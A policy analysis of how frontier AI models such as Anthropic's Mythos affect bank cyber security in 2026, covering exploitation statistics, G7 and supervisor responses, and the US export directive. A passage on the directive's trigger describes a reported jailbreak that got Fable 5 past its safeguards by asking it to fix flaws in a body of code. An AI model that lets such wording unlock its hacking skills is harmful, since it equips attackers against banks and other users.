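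Outsiders can check only a small part of this. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report for VulnCheck, which tracks attacks on software, Garrity (2026) compared Anthropic's findings with public records. In May, Anthropic had opened a ledger for disclosing vulnerabilities and said its Claude models had identified 23,019 findings. Garrity could match only 126 of them to entries in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known vulnerabilities, and attackers had used one of those. He also complained that the ledger had not grown since its launch, although more than 150 findings had passed Anthropic's own disclosure deadline.

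Some of the missing findings may have been wrong or trivial. Others may be waiting for a patch, since responsible finders keep quiet until one exists. Vulnerabilities in a bank's private software rarely get a CVE number. It would be reassuring if the missing findings were wrong or trivial, but if they are waiting for patches, thousands of known vulnerabilities remain open. Garrity's count does not show which explanation is right.

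### The attacks in South Korea and Japan

In 2026 attackers hit several banks and other financial companies in South Korea. The country's authorities said the attackers might have used AI, and its president spoke of signs that they had, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing the Financial Times. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reported that CrowdStrike pointed to a Chinese-speaking attacker who used ARTEX, a Chinese AI agent.

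Japanese companies in several industries suffered a similar wave of attacks at the same time, and the attackers leaked the data of millions of people. Nobody had confirmed a link to AI when ABC Color reported on the attacks, but experts and Japanese media thought the attackers had probably used AI agents. The finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, was worried enough to raise the risks of AI with her G7 counterparts.

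So the Korean case rests on official suspicion and one security company's attribution, and the Japanese case on informed guesswork. Proof that the attackers used AI would not show how much it helped them, since drafting an email with a chatbot also counts as using AI. The harm reported in Japan was leaked data, which is bad for customers but much less serious than a failed payment system. If CrowdStrike is right about ARTEX, tighter control of Mythos Preview probably would not have prevented the Korean attacks, though an agent made in one country can run on a model from another.

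### How quickly attackers use vulnerabilities

According to IMF figures relayed by LB.ua, attackers used more than 70 percent of vulnerabilities on or before the day of disclosure in 2026, against about 20 percent in 2018. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu 2026), published on the IMF's blog in October, gives a slightly different version. It says that in more than 70 percent of reported cases, software providers had almost no time to write a patch before attackers struck, more than double the share in 2021.

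The 70 percent figure is a share of the vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, according to the June note by Adrian and colleagues. Most vulnerabilities never reach that group. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck recorded about 14 newly exploited vulnerabilities for every 1,000 that entered the CVE catalogue. If 70 percent of those 14 came under attack by disclosure day, that would be about 10 for every 1,000.

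The numbers in the June note come from the website Zero Day Clock. The October post very probably draws on it too, since the site's figures were 31 percent for 2021 and 73.2 percent for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI* (2026).

In March a specialist who writes as Jericho and works on a competing commercial database criticised the site's data in *Zero Day Clock* (2026). Few organisations recorded exploitation systematically in 2018, so the site has little data for the early years. It also takes its disclosure dates from the CVE system, which can be late. Suppose a researcher publishes a vulnerability on 1 March, attackers use it on 5 March and the CVE entry appears on 10 March. The site would record an attack five days before disclosure, although defenders had four days' warning. The site lists this lag as a limitation. For 2024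 it counted 320 vulnerabilities that attackers used before disclosure, while Jericho's database counted 89.

The current year may also look worse now than it will later. If the site groups vulnerabilities by year of disclosure, the 2026 group contains only those that attackers have already used. A vulnerability published in May 2026 that criminals first use in 2028 will join the group then and lower the share.

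Other counts are lower. VulnCheck found that 23.43 percent of the exploited vulnerabilities it recorded in the first half of 2026 showed signs of attack on or before the day they were published, down from 28.93 percent in 2025. Qualys looked at 52 vulnerabilities in active use and found that attackers had used half of them before disclosure. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 that attackers had used before a patch existed, within its recent yearly range of 60 to 100. These organisations track different sets of vulnerabilities, and none of them sees every attack.

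The rise from 20 to 70 percent is therefore weak evidence that AI has transformed attacks, and much of the increase came before Mythos Preview existed. The evidence that attackers are getting faster in general is better. Garrity found that the median time from a vulnerability's publication to its first known use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026. Faster patching helps a bank with vulnerabilities that attackers reach after 80 days, but not with those they use before a patch exists. For those, the bank depends on its internal barriers and its ability to recover.

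### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Garrity concluded that, on the evidence so far, AI's role in finding vulnerabilities was overhyped. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 AI-assisted discoveries he examined, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities. CVE entries rose 45 percent in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, but newly exploited vulnerabilities rose only 10 percent. Attackers exploited about 200 vulnerabilities within a month of publication, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025.

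His explanation is that defenders are getting more from the models than attackers are. A developer who finds a vulnerability can patch it for everyone, and an attacker who finds it later gains nothing against patched machines. He did not dismiss the risk, and he expected to learn more as strong models became more widely available. His company sells intelligence about attacks, so it has no obvious financial reason to play them down.

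This is limited reassurance. His data cover a period when the strongest models were mostly available to defenders whom Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen, so the data cannot show what happens when criminals have equivalent ones. The data also mostly concern finding flaws, and repairs have not kept up.

In *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, Qualys examined more than a billion repair records from 10,000 organisations over four years. The volume of critical vulnerabilities grew 6.5-fold, and the percentage still open after 7 days and after 30 days rose. Qualys estimates that a third of vulnerable machines and programs remained unpatched 21 days after disclosure, and 12 percent after 90 days. Qualys sells tools for managing patches, so it has an interest in the problem looking large, but the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* also argues that vulnerabilities are being reported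 faster than people can check, rank and repair them. In April 2026 the American agency that runs the main public vulnerability database began prioritising vulnerabilities already in use by attackers and those in software that the federal government uses. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has warned that advanced models find vulnerabilities faster than financial firms can fix them.

AI may help defenders find flaws as much as it helps attackers and still leave defenders worse off for a while, because finding a flaw now takes hours and fixing it takes weeks. AI may also speed up repairs by writing and testing patches, but a bank still has to approve each change to a system that handles live payments.

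The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview got further in the simulated attacks when it could use more computing power, with no sign of levelling off at the limit of the test. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Willison (2026) reports the software writer Drew Breunig's conclusion that to make a system safe, its owner has to spend more on finding exploits than attackers will. A large bank can probably afford that, but smaller institutions may not be able to. Adrian and colleagues expect the gap to be widest in emerging and developing economies, where banks run much of the same software with fewer security staff and less access to the strongest defensive tools.

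## April and May 2026: unequal access and the Paris communiqué

Access also differed among rich countries. JPMorganChase was the only bank among Project Glasswing's launch partners, and the next banks to receive Mythos Preview were American too. Reuters reported in *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (2026) that by 20 April 2026 Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs had said publicly that they had the model and that, according to sources, Bank of America and Citigroup were testing it. Senior bankers and regulators in Europe knew of no European institution with access.

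Banks without the model still gained something from Glasswing, because they can install the patch whenever Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a vulnerability that Mythos Preview has found in software they run. But a large bank also runs a lot of software it wrote itself, some of it decades old, and no outside company is likely to search that code for vulnerabilities. The Paris bank had to search its own code with weaker tools than its American competitors had.

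Noonan, Johnson and colleagues (2026) reported in *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* that, after several weeks of testing, the initial alarm at some large American banks had given way to a long list of repairs. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, thought the bank had hundreds of people working on them full time.

Access was also contentious within the United States, where some banks that lacked the model questioned whether JPMorgan had received an advantage. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, acknowledged in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026) that banks of all sizes had expressed concern about getting access to the model.

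### The spring meetings in Washington

Within days of Anthropic's announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of large Wall Street banks. The Bank of Canada met with Canada's major banks on 10 April, according to The Star's *Bank of Canada, major lenders met on Anthropic AI cyber risk* (2026).

On 12 April, the day before the spring meetings of the IMF and World Bank, the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said on American television that the world could not protect the international monetary system against massive cyber risks. She asked countries to cooperate, because a problem the United States had addressed at home could easily appear elsewhere, according to AFP's *IMF chief warns global monetary system not ready for AI cyber threats* (2026).

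The ministers and central bankers who gathered in Washington that week knew little about Mythos. Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, said that it "requires our full attention" and that he wanted to raise it with his counterparts. Financial stability officials did not know enough to judge how far the model went beyond the cyber risks they had warned about for years. One European bank had been promised a briefing, according to The Star's *Mythos AI sparks fear and confusion among global finance elite*. A briefing can tell a bank what the model can do, but the bank needs access to the model to find the faults in its own code. Even the US Treasury's technology team was still trying to get access.

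The FSB, chaired by Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, was the obvious body to take this up. But The Star reports that it had mostly left cyber security to smaller groups such as the G7, because some members are reluctant to discuss the subject openly in a group that includes China. Banks and supervisors do not want to reveal their weaknesses to a possible attacker.

The G7's finance chiefs met in Washington on 15 April. They discussed whether the world needed an international institutional framework to oversee AI, on the grounds that no country could deal with the risks alone, according to two people familiar with the talks. One of them said there was support for exploring the idea, though nobody knew clearly how to achieve it.

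### Promises to Europe and an objection from the White House

Anthropic seemed ready to widen access quickly. On 16 April, its head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe said that British financial institutions would get Mythos within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Five days later, *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (Azhar, Dastin and Rosemain, 2026) reported that other European banks might have it within days or weeks.

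European bankers disagreed about how fast to widen access. Joachim Nagel, the president of the Bundesbank, wanted all institutions to have access, to keep competition fair and to prevent misuse. Christian Sewing, the chief executive of Deutsche Bank, said everyone was trying to get the model, but he thought it right to limit access for now.

Some evidence supported Sewing's caution. Lowenkron and Anderson reported in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that a few unauthorised people in a private online forum got into the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Every organisation that joins also adds staff and suppliers whose accounts a criminal could steal. Nagel's position has support too, because banks are so closely connected that one with weak defences endangers the rest.

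On 29 April an administration official said that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies and organisations access to Mythos. The plan would have brought the total to roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials worried Anthropic did not have enough computing power to serve them without slowing the government's own use of the model.

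Euro-area finance ministers discussed the matter at the Eurogroup meeting on 4 May. Valdis Dombrovskis, the EU's economy commissioner, confirmed that the European Commission was in contact with Anthropic and said he wanted European companies to be able to test their defences. According to Bloomberg's *EU in talks with Anthropic to get banks tested for Mythos flaws* (2026), Spain's Carlos Cuerpo urged ministers to consider using laws such as the EU's AI Act to help guarantee access. The Act looks poorly suited to this, because it sets conditions for models that companies place on the European market, and Anthropic had decided not to put Mythos on general sale.

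Governments sometimes had more access than their banks. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in April, and the Canadian government says it has access. None of the Canadian banks that journalists asked would say whether they had it, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*. A government that can test the model can warn its banks about the model's capabilities, but it can't search most of their code because it doesn't hold that code.

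### Japan's talks with Washington

Japan dealt directly with the US Treasury. On 24 April the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, met the governor of the Bank of Japan, the heads of the country's three largest banks and the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Afterwards she described the threat as "already upon us", according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026).

Bessent visited Tokyo on 12 May and met Katayama, who said it was their fifth face-to-face meeting. Officials from the three banks, MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho, met him the same day, and the American side signalled that it would look favourably on giving the banks access to Mythos, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. A source then said the banks would have it in about two weeks, according to The Star's *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos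 in about two weeks* (2026).

Two days after the visit, a working group of 36 organisations held its first meeting. Its members included the largest banks, internet banks, the Bank of Japan, and the Japanese units of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Reuters' Okasaka. Anthropic was thus advising on Japan's defences while the country's largest banks were still asking to use its model.

Anthropic owned the model, but in the talks the Japanese banks took their request to a member of the American cabinet, who was in a position to encourage them. This suggests that access that spring depended partly on relations with Washington. Smaller countries, or those on worse terms with the United States, could not count on a similar hearing.

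### What supervisors told banks to do

Banks that could not use Mythos still had to prepare for attackers who might soon have something like it. In May the Bank of England, HM Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. It says that current frontier models can already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost, and that firms which have neglected basic security are likely to become more exposed. It also says that boards should understand the risk well enough to set a direction, and that spending plans should account for systems that suppliers no longer support. The rest is largely about patching, suppliers and recovery, and authorities in the other G7 countries addressed many of the same topics.

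The British authorities want firms to rank vulnerabilities and patch them faster, more often and in larger numbers, using automation where appropriate, and to control the risks of doing so. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin from Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), makes similar points. Where a bank cannot patch at once, the bulletin suggests closing off the affected part of the network or restricting who can use it.

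Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the supervisory board of the European Central Bank (ECB), said in the ECB's *Market fragmentation is banks’ real constraint* (2026) that banks must treat even minor vulnerabilities as urgent and fix them right away. He said this was because Mythos can quickly combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which used to take a team of experts several days. Katayama, by contrast, told Jiji Press that banks might not be able to repair everything at once and would have to "decide the order of priority". She said measures to prevent deposit outflows and money laundering, for example, might come first.

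Most banks will have to follow Katayama, because staff cannot choose what to test first if everything is urgent. But Elderson's point should change how they rank flaws, since a minor flaw matters more when there are two others on the same route to the payment system.

The British statement asks firms to know which outside applications, code libraries and services their networks depend on, including open-source software, and to be ready to fix vulnerabilities that other parties find in large numbers. A bank that has never used Mythos may therefore have to install many patches from suppliers that have. The Canadian bulletin warns that some suppliers might struggle to keep their services running while making constant repairs. According to the U.S. Treasury's *AI Innovation Series* (2026), firms at a Treasury roundtable on 27 April complained that suppliers may adopt AI without telling them,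 and that risks from their suppliers' own suppliers are largely beyond their control.

For recovery, the British authorities pointed firms to practices they had published in October 2025. Japan's working group went further and considered deliberately shutting down financial systems in response to an attack using Mythos, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes Financial System Shutdown in Mythos Attack* (2026). Such a plan needs agreement beforehand, because a bank that goes offline without explanation looks much like one that attackers have taken over. On 22 May Japan's regulators urged financial institutions to prepare for many vulnerabilities being discovered at once, according to MLex's *Japan's financial sector urged to prepare for AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). The English version of their request is the Financial Services Agency's *Request Regarding “Short-Term Measures for Financial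 Institutions”* (2026).

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, paused some of their cyber examinations of the largest banks so that the banks could work on their defences, Noonan and colleagues reported. The Comptroller's office was also trying out Mythos. Examinations take up some of the people who would otherwise be repairing systems, so the pause makes sense for a few months. It also means fewer independent checks at a time of greater danger, although people familiar with the decision said examiners were still in touch with the banks about cyber security.

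In April the Federal Reserve and two other agencies had also revised their guidance on how banks should manage the risk of errors in their models. The revised guidance excludes generative AI (the kind that produces text or code) and AI agents, so it does not cover a bank's use of Mythos. Bowman said she expected banks to manage that risk through other risk management practices.

These documents did little to change the law. A footnote to the British statement says it is not intended to introduce new expectations. The Canadian bulletin mostly lists measures that institutions "can consider" and ties them to existing guidelines. New York's financial regulator issued two letters on 21 May that impose no new legal requirements, according to Willkie's *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters Addressing Heightened Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). Elderson referred banks to the Digital Operational Resilience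 Act, the EU's existing law on keeping financial firms' computer systems running. A bank that ignored this advice might still have to explain itself at its next inspection. The ECB took a more formal step on 7 July, writing to the chief executives of large banks to ask for action plans by 31 October, according to the FMA's *ECB urges banks to draw up action plans addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026).

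Elderson said euro area banks' lack of access to Mythos was "not an excuse for inaction" and that they should look for vulnerabilities with the AI tools they already had. This advice was fairly practical, because GPT-5.5 soon scored close to Mythos Preview in the AI Security Institute's tests.

### The Paris communiqué

The G7 finance ministers and central bank governors met in Paris on 18 and 19 May. Their communiqué has one sentence about frontier AI models, at the end of a paragraph on cyber security. It says that the CEG "is undertaking additional efforts" to map AI's risks and opportunities for cyber security. The group will also, "where appropriate", improve information sharing and identify best practices.

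All three tasks are useful. The CEG's 2025 statement covered AI's effects on attack and defence, but it was written before anyone had seen a model like Mythos. Best practices are worth comparing when authorities in Frankfurt tell banks to fix minor flaws at once and those in Tokyo tell them to prioritise. Information sharing could matter most. If the Bank of England learns of a vulnerability in payment software that German banks also run, it can warn the Bundesbank before criminals find it.

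But "where appropriate" lets the Bank of England decide whether to give that warning. It may have good reasons to hold back, for instance if the software's supplier has not finished the patch or the tip came from an intelligence agency. The G7 text does not specify who should settle such cases, or how quickly.

The sentence is also in the present tense, so it records work that the CEG had already begun. The ministers set no deadline for that work and requested no report on it. Elsewhere in the document they were more definite, scheduling a workshop on private credit (loans from investment funds and other non-bank lenders) for the second half of 2026 and an update of the G7's AI dashboard for November. The update may include survey results on how businesses use AI. The paragraph on cyber security opens with "we are committed to take actions", but its example is an exercise that had already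 ended.

The communiqué does not mention access, even in its chapter on economic security, or the international framework that the finance chiefs had discussed in April. In that chapter's passage on critical minerals, the ministers object to concentrated production and "arbitrary export restrictions by third countries", so they were still worried only about dependence on countries outside the G7.

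The need for consensus probably explains some of this, since the White House had objected three weeks earlier to sharing Mythos more widely. Japan might have pressed for a commitment, but it had reason to hope for access through its own talks with Bessent.

Katayama's account of the meeting was a little firmer than the communiqué. According to Mondo Visione's *Discussions On The Second Day Of The G7 Finance Ministers* (2026), she said ministers had "agreed to strengthen information exchange among G7 experts" and to advance the work on best practices. She named Mythos, which the communiqué does not mention, and left out the communiqué's qualifier "where appropriate". Asked whether the talks had fallen short anywhere, she said some issues, including critical minerals, needed more work before the leaders met at Évian in June. Jiji Press reported that the G7 would draw up concrete measures on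 AI in time for that summit, but the communiqué does not promise this.

The communiqué therefore required very little. The CEG had to continue its work, and its member authorities could expect requests for information, which they were free to refuse. The Paris bank's duties under European law did not change, and it still needed Anthropic's agreement, and in practice the US government's, to use Mythos.

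Ten days later, on 29 May, British banks still lacked access too. Bailey said that Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis but that this was "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration" (Milliken, 2026, *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*). He could not explain why the process differed from one AI company to another. He added that national approaches would not be enough because banks are so heavily interconnected.

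European Commission officials had meanwhile arranged to visit Anthropic in San Francisco to ask for access. At the start of June the company agreed to let ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). An earlier report had said that Japan's largest banks would have Mythos in about two weeks. Seven weeks after that report, in early July, Jiji Press still described Katayama as negotiating with the United States for access.

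## June to October 2026: the American access ban and the trusted partners idea

While banks in London, Paris and Tokyo waited for Mythos Preview, the American government was working out how to examine such models before their makers released them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, was already testing unreleased models that developers volunteered. Anthropic and OpenAI had taken part since 2024, and many other leading developers joined them in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida policy institute that prefers voluntary testing to compulsion. Developers did not need the government's permission to release a model, so the test results served as advice to both sides.

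### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which includes two measures that matter for banks.

The first is a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to form it with the National Security Agency (NSA), the federal cyber security agency CISA, and any AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure that wanted to join. If five banks used AI models to search the same payment program in the same week, they might all find the same flaw. The developer would then have to read five reports about it, while other parts of the program went unsearched. The clearinghouse would divide up the searching, check that reported vulnerabilities are real, decide which ones developers should fix first and help distribute the patches.

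This is a sensible use of the Treasury, which already knows the banks and jointly chairs the CEG. It also addresses the right problem, since repairs have fallen behind discoveries. But the order gives no role to foreign authorities. The Paris bank would benefit when a supplier issued a patch, as it does from Project Glasswing, or if the Treasury chose to warn the Banque de France.

The second measure is a framework for releasing new models, and several departments had 60 days to design it. The director of the NSA would use classified tests to decide when a model's hacking capabilities make it a "covered frontier model". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they gave it to other "trusted partners". Developers and the government would choose those partners together, and the public would get access after them.

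Trump did not define a trusted partner or say whether a foreign company could be one. He told the Department of Homeland Security to help American community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The instruction did not cover foreign banks.

The order also states that this part does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing" system. Ten days later the Commerce Department used different legal powers to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic.

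### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model but differ in their safeguards and customers. Fable 5 passes risky requests about cyber security or biology to a less capable model, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that anyone could use Fable 5, while Anthropic reserved Mythos 5 for its Glasswing partners.

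Mythos Preview, which had alarmed finance ministers in April, was a separate release that came before Mythos 5. Many news reports call both models "Mythos", which makes it hard to tell which one a foreign organisation had. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reported that before the ban Anthropic had given Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries. This was almost certainly Mythos Preview, because Mythos 5 had been out for only three days when the ban came. The sectors Anthropic listed for these organisations included healthcare, communications, power and water, but not finance.

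The Paris bank could buy Fable 5 from 9 June. Its programmers would have found the model useful for ordinary work but poor for finding vulnerabilities, because Anthropic had tried to block that use. Anthropic also kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and a bank might not want its private code stored on another company's computers for that long.

### The June directive

On Friday 12 June, at 1 pm Washington time, government officials told Anthropic to withdraw both models within 90 minutes or face licensing restrictions. This gave the company a chance to pull the models before any legal order existed. *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models* (Demir, 2026) took this account from Axios, whose source referred to Anthropic as "we" and so was probably on the company's side. According to the source, the officials cited a threat to national security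 but gave no details. Anthropic asked what the threat was so that it could fix it, and the deadline passed.

Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 pm (11:21 pm in Paris), according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Because of the time difference, European newspapers date the shutdown to 13 June.

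The directive was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic would need a separate licence before supplying the models "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties and explained how to apply for a licence, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

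Lutnick had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off all users because, it said, it could not block only the foreign ones at such short notice. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a French trader on a temporary visa in New York is also a foreign national. Anthropic would have had to establish the nationality of every customer, of whom it said there were hundreds of millions, and each mistake could have broken the law. American banks that used Mythos 5 also lost access to it.

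Anthropic kept its other models available. Organisations that already had Mythos Preview apparently kept their access, although Lutnick's phrase "the Mythos or Fable models" was loose enough to include Mythos Preview.

### The reasons for the directive

In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not describe any case of this happening or explain why the risk had grown that week.

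The immediate trigger seems to have been a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets a model past its safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Amazon had raised the problem with the government, and that the administration thought Anthropic had failed to respond seriously.

Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws in it. The company said that the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that GPT-5.5 could find them too. A universal jailbreak would be much worse because it would unlock most of the model's hacking skills at once, but no tester had found one. More than a hundred cyber security leaders supported Anthropic on the main point in an open letter, according to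 the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

Outsiders cannot tell who was right, because neither side published the demonstration that day. But the dispute shows why the safeguards are awkward for banks. A bank that wants to protect itself would ask a model to read its code and fix the flaws, which is the same request that worried the government.

Anthropic had also tested Fable 5 with the government for weeks before the launch, and Axios's source said that the government had approved its release. If so, approval from one part of the government did not protect Anthropic from an order by another. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau at Commerce, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported. The Treasury, which had spent May discussing Japanese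 access to Mythos, apparently had no formal opportunity to comment on an order that closed a newer Mythos model to every foreigner.

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. In March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk after a disagreement over whether the military could use Anthropic's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. This history may have affected how quickly Commerce acted, but a real security concern could have led to the same order.

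### Whether Commerce had the power

Commerce usually controls exports by publishing a list of goods and technologies that need a licence. It can also notify a single company, through an "is-informed letter", that a particular export needs a licence. Lutnick chose this route, which is fast and requires no public consultation.

He relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations let the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

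Mayer Brown, a law firm, sees several weak points. Under the 2018 Act, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use something else, such as the drawings for a machine part. Lutnick did not say what people need Fable 5 to make or use. A January 2025 rule had covered model weights, but the Trump administration had stopped enforcing it, and Anthropic was not sending its weights to anyone.

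A larger difficulty is that Anthropic supplied both models as hosted services, so customers never received the models themselves. Commerce had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. The cloud computing industry has relied on those opinions. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access. This suggests that some legislators thought Commerce did not yet have that power.

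The worldwide scope was also new. A risk of diversion to Chinese or Russian military intelligence would ordinarily justify controls on exports to China and Russia, but Lutnick used it to require a licence for Canadians. The firm accepted that the models' reported skills gave the government some factual basis for concern, and it thought Commerce might have meant only to deal with the hacking abilities of a few models.

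One customer, Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued to have the directive struck down, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The case was still pending when Commerce withdrew the controls.

If remote access counts as an export, the consequences for foreign banks extend well beyond Anthropic's models. Commerce could then, in principle, order an American cloud company to stop serving a foreign bank without first changing any published rule. Security products that search for vulnerabilities would be the most likely targets.

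### Évian: the statement and the lunch

The G7 leaders met at Évian on 15 June, three days after the directive, and Lutnick came with Trump. The leaders' statement on growth, issued on 17 June, contains the only agreed passage on frontier AI and finance. Their request to the CEG closely follows the finance ministers' May communiqué.

The leaders also wanted the finance track to consider what AI means for productivity and jobs, and they encouraged more dialogue between cyber security agencies and existing G7 groups. More dialogue could be useful because in many countries the cyber security agency hears about a new vulnerability before the central bank does. The partner countries, Egypt, Kenya and South Korea, supported the statement too. The leaders set no date for any of this work.

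They did not mention access to models. The sentence in which they "call on all countries to avoid arbitrary export restrictions" is in a paragraph about energy, fertiliser and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. In Paris the finance ministers had aimed a similar phrase at countries outside the G7. The Évian wording applies to all countries, so a French official could quote it to Washington in a dispute over AI, although the American delegation surely did not read it that way when it agreed.

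On 17 June the leaders had a working lunch with technology executives. The chief executives of twelve AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, France's Mistral, Canada's Cohere and Japan's Sakana AI, attended, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, spoke about the serious risks of frontier AI and the need to protect finance, telecommunications and electricity. The ministry's summary does not mention her asking for access to American models, which Japan was seeking through its finance minister.

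Amodei, whose company had switched off its two newest models five days earlier, asked for international cooperation on "structured access" to frontier models, according to ICT Business' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group*. He also wanted a trade framework for chips that excluded China. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international forum to set testing standards. Von der Leyen argued for European access and praised American moves to make AI companies introduce powerful models responsibly, Reuters reported. She probably meant both messages for Trump and Lutnick.

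### The trusted partners scheme

The more important conversation for banks took place on the sidelines of the summit. At the opening dinner on 15 June, representatives of several countries talked with American officials, mainly Lutnick, about giving selected "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. Rose and colleagues cite anonymous diplomatic sources for this account, and the Financial Times had reported the idea first.

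One of the sources said the partners could be countries or companies. If France were the partner, the French government might decide which French banks qualified, and the Paris bank could make its case to a ministry it knows. If companies were the partners, the bank would have to persuade Anthropic or the Commerce Department directly, competing with every other foreign company that wanted to join. Large banks with offices in Washington would do this better than small ones.

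A scheme would also need a rule about which staff could use the models. The Paris bank employs people of many nationalities, and Lutnick had said he worried that the models could reach Chinese or Russian military intelligence. Washington might ask a foreign bank to limit access to citizens of approved countries. European employment law could make that difficult, since it restricts treating staff differently because of their origin.

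The diplomats did not describe any agreed terms. After the summit it was still unclear who would choose the partners, which models the scheme would cover, and whether partners would get notice before losing access. French President Emmanuel Macron nevertheless expected progress on wider access within weeks, Stargardter reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

### From a list to the end of the controls

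On 26 June, two weeks after the directive, Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter allowing it to supply Mythos 5, without a licence, to the organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", Axios reported.

This dealt with the staffing problem only for the listed American organisations. A French engineer who worked for a listed company in New York could use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic described the listed organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure, so the engineer's former colleagues at the Paris bank still could not use it. At Évian, "trusted partners" had meant foreigners who might get access, but Mayer Brown now used the term for the American organisations that already had access.

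OpenAI went through a similar process on the same day without receiving an export control letter. It had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners, whose identities it shared with the government. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the group as apparently a small set of American companies. OpenAI said it hoped to offer the model more widely within weeks while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

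Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on Tuesday 30 June. He wrote on X that nobody needed a licence for them any longer, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fortune (2026) reported that he also said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable was in "alignment" with American interests. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after a 19-day absence.

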